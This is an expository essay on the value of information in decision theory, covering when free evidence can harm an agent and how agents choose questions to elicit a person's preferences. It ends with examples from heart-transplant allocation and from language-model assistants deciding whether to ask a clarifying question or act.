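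Before choosing, the agent can find out for free whether its ticket is one of the first 11. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000 and the choice doesn't matter. If it is, the risky lottery has a 10/11 chance of paying $2,000, which is worth about 1,653 to this agent, so it will choose that one. If the agent finds out, it will therefore get the risky lottery's payoff whichever ticket it has, and it now values that lottery at 990.1. It would pay up to $9.90 to avoid finding out.

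The economist Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that the same problem arises, with or without squaring, under any theory that breaks the independence axiom, which requires an agent ranking two options to ignore any outcome they share. Ye explains why in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. The cautious agent prefers the safe lottery only because of the $1,000 that both lotteries pay on tickets 12 to 100. News that rules those tickets out reverses its preference, so it expects the news to make it choose an option it now considers worse.

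Buchak accepts this consequence in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), arguing that it can be rational not to look for evidence if the possible gains don't make up for the risk that it will be misleading. In the lottery, the news costs the agent $1,000 if it holds ticket 1 and earns it $1,000 if it holds any of the next ten. An expected-utility maximizer would always accept that trade, but an agent that gives more weight to the worst case may not.

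Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that avoiding evidence can make sense for such an agent as an inquirer, as well as in practical terms. If the agent cares only about the accuracy of its beliefs and weighs risks to accuracy in the same cautious way, avoiding evidence can still be the better option.

A designer can test for this kind of caution by offering the two lotteries again, but with tickets 12 to 100 paying nothing in either. The agent with squared weights now values the safe lottery at 12.1 and the risky one at 20, so it switches to the risky one. An agent that switches between the two versions would pay to avoid some free information.

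### Agents with a range of probabilities

An agent with very little evidence may have no good reason to settle on a single probability. Some theorists therefore give it imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability functions that fit what it knows. Free evidence can widen the range of probabilities that this set assigns to a claim, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) uses a painted coin to show that free information can make an agent worse off. Jack knows whether some claim A is true. The agent has no idea, so its probabilities for A range from 0 to 1. Jack paints over both sides of a fair coin, writes whichever of "A" and "not A" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, and tosses it. The agent can bet on heads, winning $100 if right and losing $90 if wrong. The coin is fair, so the bet has an expected value of $5.

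Suppose the agent looks at the coin before betting and sees "A". The coin has landed heads if and only if A is true, so the probability of heads is now the same as the probability of A, which could be almost anything. Seeing "not A" would leave the agent just as uncertain. Philosophers call this widening of the range of possible probabilities "dilation".

Whether dilation does harm depends on the agent's decision rule. One cautious rule, maximin, ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across the probabilities in the set and picks the highest. After looking, the bet's lowest expected utility is close to −90, so the agent declines it and gets 0. Without looking, it would bet and expect 5 under every probability in its set. It should therefore pay up to $5 not to look.

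A more permissive rule, maximality, rejects an act only if some other act is better under every probability in the set. After looking, the agent may bet or stay out. The rule allows the agent to pay a small amount to remain ignorant, but doesn't require it. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have shown that one version of the rule also always permits accepting the free evidence.

Molinari offers a partial solution by treating an agent as valuing evidence if it trusts its informed self, the version of itself that has updated on that evidence. Molinari proves that agents with imprecise probabilities always do this in one sense: the agent finds a gamble favorable on the assumption that its informed self finds it favorable under every probability.

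This result suggests how designers can make looking safe when an agent chooses between two options. The agent provisionally picks one option, looks, and switches only if the other is now better under every probability in its set. Judged by the agent's present probabilities, this policy is at least as good as sticking with the first option without looking. In the painted coin case, the agent would provisionally bet, find no clear reason to change, and keep a bet worth 5. This is only a partial fix, because the result covers only choices between two options and doesn't suit agents that use maximin.

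Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant to what the agent wants to predict. A designer can check for dilation, where the range of probabilities widens whatever the answer turns out to be, by updating the whole set on each possible answer. If the range widens every time, looking may make the agent worse off.

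### Evidence that does not form a partition

Good's theorem also requires that exactly one of the possible answers is true and that the agent can tell which one it has received. Observations of the physical world don't always meet this condition. *The Value of Biased Information* (Das, 2023) describes someone about to look at a wall that is 99% likely to be red and 1% likely to be white but lit by a red lamp. It will look red either way. If the observer takes in "the wall is red" as evidence, they will become certain that it is red even if it is white.

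Now the observer has to choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and 0 otherwise, and a sure payment of 0.995. Before looking, the observer values the bet at 0.99, so the sure payment is better. After looking, the observer is certain to choose the bet. By their initial probabilities, looking therefore lowers their expected payoff by 0.005.

This case involves false evidence, which Good's theorem excludes. Das shows that evidence can do harm even if it is always true. Suppose a wall is 99% likely to be both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance each that it is white sandalwood under a red lamp or ordinary red wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. Sight and smell never both fail. When one fails, the observer learns only what the other correctly reports, and doesn't realize that anything is missing. Conditionalizing on just "it is red" or just "it is sandalwood" raises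 the probability of red sandalwood to about 99.5%. If both senses work, it rises to 100%. The observer's confidence goes up in every case, so a sure payment of 0.9925 looks better than the bet on red sandalwood beforehand but worse afterwards.

Evidence can also be misleading every time. Ye gives a version of an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which a clock's single hand points to one of four unmarked positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. From a distance, the observer can rule out only the position opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, the observer is left with 4, 1 and 2, two of which are even. If it is at 2, two of the three remaining positions are odd. A bet on odd or even wins 0.4 if right and loses 0.6 if wrong, so someone who hasn't looked should make neither bet. Someone who looks will be 2/3 confident in the wrong answer, bet on it and lose 0.6, wherever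 the hand is.

In Das's cases, the warning sign is that the agent's probability for a claim rises whatever it observes. When evidence forms a partition and the agent conditionalizes, its possible new probabilities average out to its old one, so they can't all be higher. Das proves that if they are all higher, there is some possible decision in which free evidence harms the agent. A designer can test for this by simulating the observations and comparing the average of the agent's later probabilities with its original probability.

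Some departures from a partition are harmless. Suppose the observer in the first case learns that the wall is red when it is red, and learns nothing when it is white. Looking then helps, because they take the bet when it is certain to win and otherwise keep the sure payment.

For a machine, the obvious fix is to treat the sensor's report as the evidence, instead of what the report seems to show. "The camera registered red" is true in both versions of the first case, so the probability that the wall is red stays at 99%. Das has two objections to treating only appearances as evidence. First, people can misjudge even their own sensations. Someone who expects hot water, for example, may briefly mistake ice-cold water for it. Second, anyone who starts from appearances alone needs some prior reason to think they are not deceptive. The second objection seems less serious for a machine, because its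 designer can measure how often the sensor is wrong and build in that rate. The first still applies to any agent that can misread its own records.

### Infinitely many possibilities

Standard probability theory is countably additive, which means the probabilities of a list of separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true, even if the list is infinite. Some theorists require this only for finite lists. They can then describe a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number has probability 0, although some number is certain to win.

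Neth notes that giving up countable additivity can also make an agent avoid information. Suppose an agent thinks a hidden number is equally likely to have come from an infinite lottery, in which each number has probability zero, or from counting the tosses of a fair coin until it lands heads. Each number has a positive probability if it came from the coin, so whatever number the agent sees, it becomes certain that the coin produced it. A bet that wins 1 if the number came from the coin and loses 2 if it came from the lottery is worth −0.5 before the agent looks, but the agent would always accept it after looking. It should therefore pay up to 0.5 not to see the number.

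The problem doesn't arise when the set of states is finite, and Neth's argument uses only a finite set. A designer might run into the problem after giving an agent a flat prior over a quantity with no upper limit. Setting an upper limit on the quantity removes the problem.

### Acts that are evidence about the state

Good's proof averages the value of each act over the possible answers, using the same probability for each answer whichever act the agent later chooses. That is a mistake if the act affects the answer or is evidence about it.

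The standard case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box containing $1,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about the state, so it values taking only the closed box at $990,000 and recommends it.

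Suppose the agent can look inside the closed box before choosing. Whatever it sees, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, so it takes both. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. Looking first therefore has an expected value of only 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, and the agent should pay a great deal not to look.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes, so it recommends taking both boxes whether or not the agent looks first, and looking does no harm. But Das notes that free information can also do harm under this theory, in cases where the agent's act changes the state of the world.

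A designer can check this assumption by estimating the probability of each answer separately for each act the agent might later choose. If these probabilities differ, Good's theorem doesn't apply. This could matter for software, because anyone with a copy of a program may be able to predict what it will do by running it in advance.

### When other people hear the news

Good's theorem compares the same set of acts before and after learning, but news can make other people withdraw their offers. The economist Jack Hirshleifer published an early example in 1971. Suppose one of two people will receive $100 and the other nothing, with equal probability, and each person's utility is the square root of the money they end up with. If they agree in advance to share the money, each gets $50, for a utility of 7.07. If they don't, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an expected utility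 of 5.

If a free and accurate public announcement names the winner before they agree to share, the winner has no reason to share, so no agreement is possible. Each person's expected utility before the announcement is then 5, which is 2.07 lower than without it. An announcement made after they have signed does no harm. The same problem affects health insurance, because people can't insure one another against a disease once everyone knows who has it.

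The outcome also depends on who knows that someone has the information. If one person secretly learns the result before the agreement, that person can refuse to share after winning and agree to share after losing. This raises their expected utility to 8.54 and lowers the other person's to 3.54. But if the other person knows about the secret look, they will realize that anyone still willing to share must have lost, and they will refuse too. Both then return to an expected utility of 5. The first person can't prevent this by ignoring the result, because the other person still knows they have it.

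Public news can have benefits that offset this harm. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects. News helps people prepare for their own losses but limits how much risk they can trade. When trading risk is the better protection, public information is bad for society even if it is free and precise. In the two-person example, the announcement would leave both better off in expectation only if the loser could use the early warning to earn more than about $17.

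The designer of an agent that works among other people should therefore calculate the value of information at least twice, first with everyone else's offers held fixed and then with the offers they would make if they knew what the agent had learned. Subtracting the second value from the first gives the amount the agent loses because others react.

### Dropping the rule or the rival theories

The failures in risk-weighted and imprecise theories can be read in two opposite ways. Many decision theorists think it obvious that a rational agent should accept free information before choosing, so they count these failures against the theories. Wakker drew this conclusion about theories that break the independence axiom. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that expected utility theory with a single, countably additive probability function was the only theory they knew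 of that never requires or permits paying to avoid free data.

Neth replies that expected utility theory fails this test too, because maximizing expected utility can require an agent to refuse free information when it has reasonable doubts about how it will update. Neth concludes that the rule against refusing free information is false, so breaking it is not a good reason to reject a rival theory.

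The critics can retreat to a narrower rule, that free information is worth accepting if the agent is certain to respond to it rationally. Ye states the principle with this condition, as do Campbell-Moore and Salow. Ann doesn't meet the condition, so she isn't a counterexample to the narrower rule. The cautious lottery player pays to stay ignorant even when meeting it. Neth's argument therefore defeats the rule as a general instruction but doesn't answer much of the objection to the rival theories. Neth's best reply is that even an agent sure of its own rationality may doubt that conditionalization is the rational way to update, and the proof covers that doubt too.

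Neth's view also has a drawback. *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (2023) argues that an agent with these doubts can rationally make a series of choices that together guarantee a loss. Many theorists regard this as a sure sign of irrationality, but Neth disagrees with them here too. The same work argues that existing proposals for beneficial AI assume too much rationality, which matters for machines that wait for human approval.

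Ye defends a rule that both sides could accept, which is that free evidence can't make an agent worse off if the agent is certain to follow whichever plan looks best in advance. More evidence lets the agent plan a different act for each thing it might observe, and it can still plan to do the same thing whatever it sees. The lottery player could find out about its ticket and take the safe lottery anyway. The observer of the clock could plan to bet against whichever answer the look seems to favor, and would win 0.4 every time.

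The plan is hard to follow once the agent's preferences have changed. The lottery player would have to accept $1,000 even though it values the other lottery at 1,653. A designer may be able to build this commitment into a machine more easily than a person could keep to it. But the commitment wouldn't help the bettor that misreads the forecast, because following the plan depends on reading the forecast correctly.

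## Choosing questions about what a person wants

An agent that acts for someone else may know a lot about the world but very little about what that person wants. Preference elicitation means finding out a person's utility function, usually by asking questions, in order to act on it. Questions take the person's time, so the agent has to decide which ones are worth asking. If it treats the utility function as another unknown fact, it can choose questions by their value of information.

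### The utility function as an unknown

Under utility uncertainty, the agent has a probability distribution over candidate utility functions instead of a single known one. It also needs a set of questions it could ask, a rule for when to stop, and a model of how people answer. The model gives the probability of each answer r from a person with utility function u. Good's formula, with candidate utility functions in place of states of the world, gives the value of a question as

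Σ P(r) × max E[u(a) | r] − max E[u(a)],

where a is an act and E averages over the candidate functions.

Suppose an agent has to book someone a holiday. With probability 0.6, the person values the sea at 10 and the mountains at 0. Otherwise, they value the sea at 0 and the mountains at 8. Without asking, the agent does best to book the sea, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 for the mountains. If the agent asks which the person prefers and the answer is always right, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so the answer is worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2.

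People misread questions and misjudge their own tastes, so suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Chance that the person prefers the sea | Value of booking the sea | Value of booking the mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 0.56 | 0.86 | 8.57 | 1.14 |
| Mountains | 0.44 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 5.82 |

The agent should still follow the answer, and it can expect 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 5.82 = 7.36. The question is now worth 1.36.

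Whether the agent should ask again depends on the first answer. If the person said "sea", one more answer can't change the booking, because a reply of "mountains" would only return the agent to its original beliefs. If the person said "mountains", a second answer with independent errors is worth about 1.02. If each question costs 0.5, the agent should stop after "sea" and ask again after "mountains".

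### How the method developed

In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of "adaptive utility" for people who are unsure of their own tastes. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, illustrates it with a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. If the shopper will buy fruit only once, they should choose using the average of their candidate utility functions. If they will buy fruit every day, trying a banana also helps them decide what to buy later. Houlding also describes Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane's study of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they seek only the best immediate result.

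Cyert and DeGroot thought that the prospect of learning should affect a person's first choice even if the same information will arrive whatever they choose. Houlding calls this a mistake, arguing that such information favors no option over another. Houlding is right if the first choice has no effect on later ones. But someone who expects to learn more about their tastes before a trip has a good reason to buy a refundable ticket, even though they would learn the same things with a nonrefundable one.

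Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, considered a machine that advises a person but is uncertain about what that person wants. Their example was prenatal testing, where tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about each outcome. The machine's prior over her utility function came from the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, recorded in an earlier study.

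The program asks questions called standard gambles. A patient might choose between living with a certain condition and taking a pill that cures it with probability s and otherwise kills painlessly. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, refusing the pill means the condition's utility is at least s. There are infinitely many possible values of s, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question always sets s to a value at which two courses of action have equal expected utility. Other values divide the possible utilities at a point that matters less to the decision.

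After each answer, the program updates its probabilities and calculates the expected loss from stopping, which is how much worse its current recommendation is likely to be than the best one for that patient. It stops when this loss falls below a set limit. In the holiday example, the expected loss is 1.14 after "sea" and 2.73 after "mountains", so with a limit of 2 the agent would ask again only after "mountains".

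The prenatal model had 108 outcomes, but with the looser of two limits the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. Most of a patient's utility function makes no difference to which test is best for her. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the worst was 0.28. The answers in these experiments came from recorded utility functions, so the results don't account for mistakes real patients would make.

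To avoid the failures of the program's one-step estimates, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) replaced them with a plan for the whole conversation. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The agent can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a decision, which ends the conversation. Solving a problem with four outcomes took hours, but the agent could do that work in advance and then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The approximations were rough, and the agent sometimes got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

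People often find it easier to pick from a list than to compare gambles. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied questions that ask a person to choose a favorite from a set of options. They showed that, under general assumptions, the best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, which is the set from which the person's own pick has the highest expected utility.

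When people answer without error, a short argument shows that the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about. Suppose the agent asks a person to choose from some set, then picks the best option overall for each possible answer. Those picks form another set, and a person choosing freely from it would do at least as well. So no question can beat recommending the best set, and asking about that set does at least as well as recommending it. This makes it much easier to search for a good question, because adding options to a recommendation set has diminishing returns, and an agent can build a good set by adding the option that improves it most at each step.

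### Different candidates have no common scale

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. This does no harm when the agent uses only one function, but elicitation requires it to average over several. Suppose the designer multiplies the mountain lover's numbers by 10, so that the mountains are worth 80 instead of 8. The new numbers describe the same person, who would make the same choice in every situation, including every gamble. But if the agent books without asking, the mountains are now worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 and the sea 6, so its best choice changes from the sea to the mountains.

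The value of asking changes too. With a perfect answer the agent can expect 6 + 32 = 38, so the answer is worth 6 instead of 3.2. The value of the 80%-reliable answer falls from 1.36 to zero, because the agent would now book the mountains whatever the person said. But adding a constant to one candidate's numbers is harmless, because it raises the value of both bookings equally.

Boutilier (2003) examined this sensitivity and asked when averaging over utility functions makes sense. Cautious decision rules have it too. Minimax regret, for example, uses no probabilities. It picks the act whose largest possible loss, compared with the best act for that person, is smallest. With the original numbers, the sea could lose 8 and the mountains 10, so the rule picks the sea. After the rescaling, the sea could lose 80, so the rule picks the mountains.

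No choice the person makes can reveal the right scale. A sea lover compares options only by a sea lover's utilities, and likewise for a mountain lover. To settle the scale, someone would have to compare being a sea lover at the sea with being a mountain lover in the mountains, and nobody can choose which to be. The choices of people who are unsure of their own tastes don't reveal the scale either. They might book the mountains because they think they are probably mountain lovers, or because they think a disappointed mountain lover would lose more than a disappointed sea lover. Their choice depends on the probability multiplied by the scale, so it can't separate the two.

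The designer therefore has to choose a scale. Boutilier's proposal applies when all the candidate functions have the same best and worst outcomes. The designer then gives the best outcome the same number in every function, such as 1, and the worst the same lower number, such as 0. Standard gambles work this way, often with full health and death as the two ends. In the holiday example, the two candidates rank different bookings best, so the designer would have to add outcomes that are best and worst under both. Houlding objects that the requirement is unreasonable for many decisions. The shared scale also assumes that the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes is equally large under every candidate.

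A cruder method rescales each candidate's utility function to run from 0 to 1, even if the candidates have different favorites. Booking the sea is then worth 0.6, and a perfect answer raises this to 1. The mountains count for as much to a mountain lover as the sea does to a sea lover, so a person who barely cares where they go has the same influence on the average as one who cares intensely. Boutilier suggests in a footnote that readers uneasy about averaging utilities could use money instead, but this works only if a dollar is worth the same to every candidate.

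Houlding proposes making the missing comparison directly. The decision maker considers each combination of an outcome and a set of tastes, gives the best combination 1 and the worst 0, and uses imagined gambles to place the rest in between. In one example, a patient doesn't know whether they care only about recovering quickly or equally about quick recovery and side effects. They score outcomes from 0 to 1 under the first set of tastes and from 0.2 to 0.7 under the second. The method allows for different favorites and different strengths of feeling, but the patient has to judge gambles that no one could ever play, and no later choice could show that the answers were wrong.

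The scale matters less as the agent learns more. Once the same act is best under every remaining candidate, rescaling can't change the decision. A perfect answer to the holiday question would settle the booking on any scale. But the agent needs a scale to decide whether the question is worth asking, and to choose if it has to act while still unsure.

### From answers to preferences

The agent observes a person's answers but not their utility function, so it must assume how the two are related. Chajewska and colleagues treat every answer as correct. Boutilier gives each type of question a fixed error rate, set at 3% in the experiments. Viappiani and Boutilier consider a constant error rate and a model in which people are more likely to pick an option the more they value it, so mistakes are most common when the options are close in value.

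Collecting more answers doesn't show which model is right. Suppose 56% of customers say they prefer the sea. The share who actually prefer it is 56% if their answers are perfectly reliable, 60% if they are 80% reliable, and 65% if they are 70% reliable. The agent could compare the answers with later bookings or satisfaction ratings, but it would need further assumptions about how those relate to utility.

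A wrong model of how reliably a person answers can make asking worse than not asking. In the holiday example, an agent that follows the answer can expect 9.2 multiplied by the answer's true reliability. If the agent assumes 80% and the truth is 60%, it expects 7.36 but gets 5.52 on average, less than the 6 it would have had by booking the sea without asking. With the correct model, it would have booked the sea even if the answer was "mountains", and its only loss would have been from asking the question.

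Asking again helps only if errors in the two answers are independent. Suppose the agent knows that the answers are 60% reliable, asks twice and gets "mountains" both times. If it treats the answers as independent, it will book the mountains. But a person who always picks the last option on the list will give the same answer each time. The second answer then adds no information, and the agent's expected utility is back to 5.52.

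Evidence from medicine suggests that such errors are common. Chajewska and colleagues note that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, and that many people answer inconsistently even after training. The order in which the interviewer varies the odds also affects the final numbers. People make the most mistakes near the point where they are indifferent, which counts against assuming a fixed error rate. Their program is partly protected from this because its questions were usually well away from that point. Some answers may be inconsistent because the person has not yet formed the preference in question.

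### Too many possible utility functions

Utility functions become harder to learn as outcomes have more features. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, describe a fairly general utility function that assumes only that a person's attitude to gambles on any one feature doesn't depend on the levels of the others. This function needs a constant for nearly every combination of features, so 10 features can require up to 1,023 constants. If utility is a weighted sum of separate scores for each feature, 10 weights are enough.

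Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that the number of questions can grow exponentially without such simplifying assumptions. They consider outcomes scored on an even number of objectives, d, and two people whose utility functions can take any form as long as utility never falls when a score rises. The agent must find the outcome with the highest total utility for the two people. If a method succeeds with probability at least two-thirds for every pair of utility functions, the number of bits it must receive in the worst case grows exponentially with d. A comparison with three possible answers (A, B or a tie) supplies at most 1.6 bits, so the number of comparisons must also grow exponentially.

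In the proof, each person has a private list of acceptable packages, each covering exactly half the objectives. A person's utility is 1 if the outcome delivers a package on their list and 0 otherwise, and no available outcome can deliver two packages. To choose the best outcome, the agent has to find a package that appears on both lists, if there is one. Computer scientists showed in the early 1990s that this takes a number of bits proportional to the number of possible packages. Six objectives allow 20 possible packages, 20 objectives allow 184,756, and 40 objectives allow about 138 billion.

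This result is about finding the exact best outcome in the worst case. It doesn't rule out finding a good outcome quickly, or finding the best one for people whose tastes are less awkward than these all-or-nothing lists. The proof also needs two people, because one person could just name an acceptable package. Still, a designer can't count on learning an arbitrary utility function by asking enough questions and has to assume some structure in advance.

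### When the true function is not a candidate

If the prior gives a utility function a probability of 0, no answer can raise that probability. For example, a holidaymaker who would much rather visit a city may still answer when the agent asks whether they prefer the sea or the mountains. The agent will then become more confident about a preference that hardly matters to them, and it will assign no value to asking about cities.

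Simple functions carry this risk even when the agent has considered every option. Ha and Haddawy give an example with two plans and two features, each feature scored from 0 to 1. Plan A scores 1 on one feature and 0 on the other, and either feature is equally likely to get the 1. Plan B does the same half the time and otherwise scores 1/3 on both. Plan A averages 1/2 on each feature and plan B only 5/12, so plan A is better for any weighted sum.

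Now suppose the person needs both features, as a diver needs clear water and a working boat, and their true utility is the two scores multiplied. Plan A is then worth 0 and plan B is worth 1/18. An agent that considers only weighted sums as candidate utilities will choose plan A. It will also value every question about the weights at 0, since no answer could change its choice. It may therefore appear to have no need to ask anything even though it has misunderstood what the person wants.

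A designer can reduce the risk by letting people answer "neither", or by keeping some probability for functions of a different form. The designer can also ask a few random questions at the end and check how well the learned function predicts the answers. If it predicts badly, the designer still has to work out whether the function has the wrong form or the people made mistakes.

### Weighing the goals of heart transplants

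Zilberstein and colleagues applied elicitation to the allocation of donor hearts in the United States, a decision with several competing goals. Earlier studies had often asked people which of two patients should come first. In this study, people instead compared the overall results of two allocation systems on six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and the distance that hearts travel. The researchers assumed that each person's utility was a weighted sum of the six. Because the set of possible policies may change, they tried to learn the weights themselves so that planners could reuse them, rather than just enough to make one decision.

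Twenty-six people from academic communities finished, answering about 40 comparisons each. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of their answers to 10 random check questions, or 80% excluding those they called too close to decide. The misses tended to be close calls, and accuracy rose to 91.2% when predictions that missed by no more than 0.1 in utility also counted as correct. Half of the participants had also explained their choices in words. Language models given those explanations predicted at most 79.2% of that group's check answers, while the weighted sums predicted 82.3%, so a weighted sum seems to have been a reasonable choice for this problem.

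Years of life gained (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28) had the largest averaged weights. The researchers trained a policy to pursue these goals and tested it in a simulation based on real records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility that a planner with perfect foresight could have reached, while the existing US policy achieved 66%.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on elicitation. A simple rule that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life scored 92%. The elicited weights mattered more for how the benefits were shared. Compared with the simple rule, the new policy gained slightly fewer years of life per heart (10.10 instead of 10.21) but raised the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%.

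The elicited utility function also supplied the scores, so the 95% is evidence that the policy serves those weights well, but not that the weights are right. To average the participants' weights, the researchers first rescaled each person's set to the same overall size, so a person with mild views about heart allocation counted as much as one with strong views.

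## Deciding whether a language-model assistant should ask or act

People who give instructions to a language-model assistant usually leave things out. Someone who types "book a flight to London" may have a price limit and a preferred departure time that the assistant can't work out by reasoning alone. It can either guess and book, or ask. In earlier elicitation programs, a designer wrote down the possible utility functions, questions and acts, but an assistant that works in ordinary language has to come up with these itself.

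A common approach is to keep asking until the assistant's confidence passes a set threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that this ignores the stakes. They tested language models on a guessing game in which naming the right animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing the right disease was worth 10. Suppose one more question would raise the chance of a right answer from 70% to 80%, and asking loses 0.2 points. The expected gain from the question is 0.1 points for the animal and 1 point for the disease, so the assistant should ask only about the disease, even though it is equally confident in both cases. An assistant that estimated these gains matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions.

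### How REVOIR decides

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller method called REVOIR. It treats the conversation as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows at the start. The method needs no extra training because it gets every quantity in the value-of-information formula by prompting an ordinary language model.

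Take the question "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" The user could mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. REVOIR goes through these steps at each turn:

1. Guess several intents. The model lists things the user might mean, usually five. Two are enough here.
2. Weight them. A second prompt scores how well each intent fits the conversation so far, and the program rescales the scores to add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the 1947 film and 0.4 for the remake.
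3. Value acting now. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each intent. "Edmund Gwenn" scores 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so its expected score is 0.6.
4. Simulate replies. The model proposes some questions and, for each one, writes the reply that a user with each intent would give.
5. Score the best act after each reply. The model updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. Asking "Which film?" leads to the right actor either way, so it is worth 1 before costs.
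6. Compare. If reading the question and replying costs the user 0.1, asking is worth 0.9 and acting is worth 0.6, so the assistant asks.

Good's theorem guarantees that, when there is no penalty for asking, a question can't lower the assistant's expected score if it picks the best act from a fixed set. REVOIR instead drafts new acts after each reply, and a draft may be poor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a limit on the expected shortfall from poor drafts. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and each draft has at least an 80% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible answer. With one draft per reply, the expected shortfall is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. With three drafts, it is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2³, or about 0.06. If there is no penalty for asking, a question is still worth asking when it would improve the best possible answer by more than this limit.

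The sum changes if the user can correct a mistake. Someone who gets the wrong actor can reply "I meant the remake", so acting also brings in information. REVOIR then values acting as

expected score now + chance of a correction × (expected score after it − cost of making it).

The estimated chance of a correction is 1 minus the largest weight. If a correction, like a question, reduces utility by 0.1, answering "Edmund Gwenn" is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, compared with 0.9 for asking. Answering is worth more because a question takes up every user's time, while only 40% of users will need to make a correction.

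This reasoning works only if mistakes do little harm. If the assistant were buying tickets and a wrong purchase carried a penalty of 0.3, acting would be worth 0.96 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.84, so it should ask first. A designer can include such a penalty in REVOIR.

### Household tasks

ADAPT is a set of simulated cooking tasks, such as making an omelet for breakfast. Each simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share of these preferences that the assistant satisfies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with published results for other methods that used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B. They also tested REVOIR on simulated users who were not in the training data or examples.

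| Method | Known personas | New personas | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompt the model to reason, then ask or act | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tune the model to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Give the model every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

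With examples, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned asker, while asking about a fifth as many questions. The examples were the known personas, so the result for new personas is the fairer test.

The rule for when to ask explains only part of these results. The REVOIR figures in the table come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each possible preference. Another version used the same rule but weighed whole sets of preferences against each other. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36%, no better than simple prompting. Calculating the value of a question helps only if the assistant has reasonable guesses about what the user might want.

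REVOIR may also have stopped asking too soon. After its roughly two questions, knowing every preference would have raised its score by another 7 to 10 points. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. Stopping early is the typical mistake of a one-step estimate, but the cause may instead have been that the model estimated the value of another question poorly.

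### Ambiguous questions

The second test, CondAmbigQA, has 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. A language model played a user who meant one of them, and also graded the final answer from 0 to 1.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a variant called REIGN that makes the same kind of guesses about the user but values a question by its information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a simpler confidence threshold came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. An assistant that values questions by information gain will ask about differences that don't affect the answer.

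Designers still use information gain to decide whether an assistant should ask or act. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, but its agent asks only when it also expects the answer to help with the task.

The differences in correctness were small. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, after an average of 5.6 questions, and REIGN's was 0.540, after 5.3. With a larger word allowance, REIGN asked as many as nine questions but did not improve. Answering at once scored 0.495, and a model that had already seen the right answer scored 0.619. Taking a vote among 20 sampled responses scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but used more than three times as much text.

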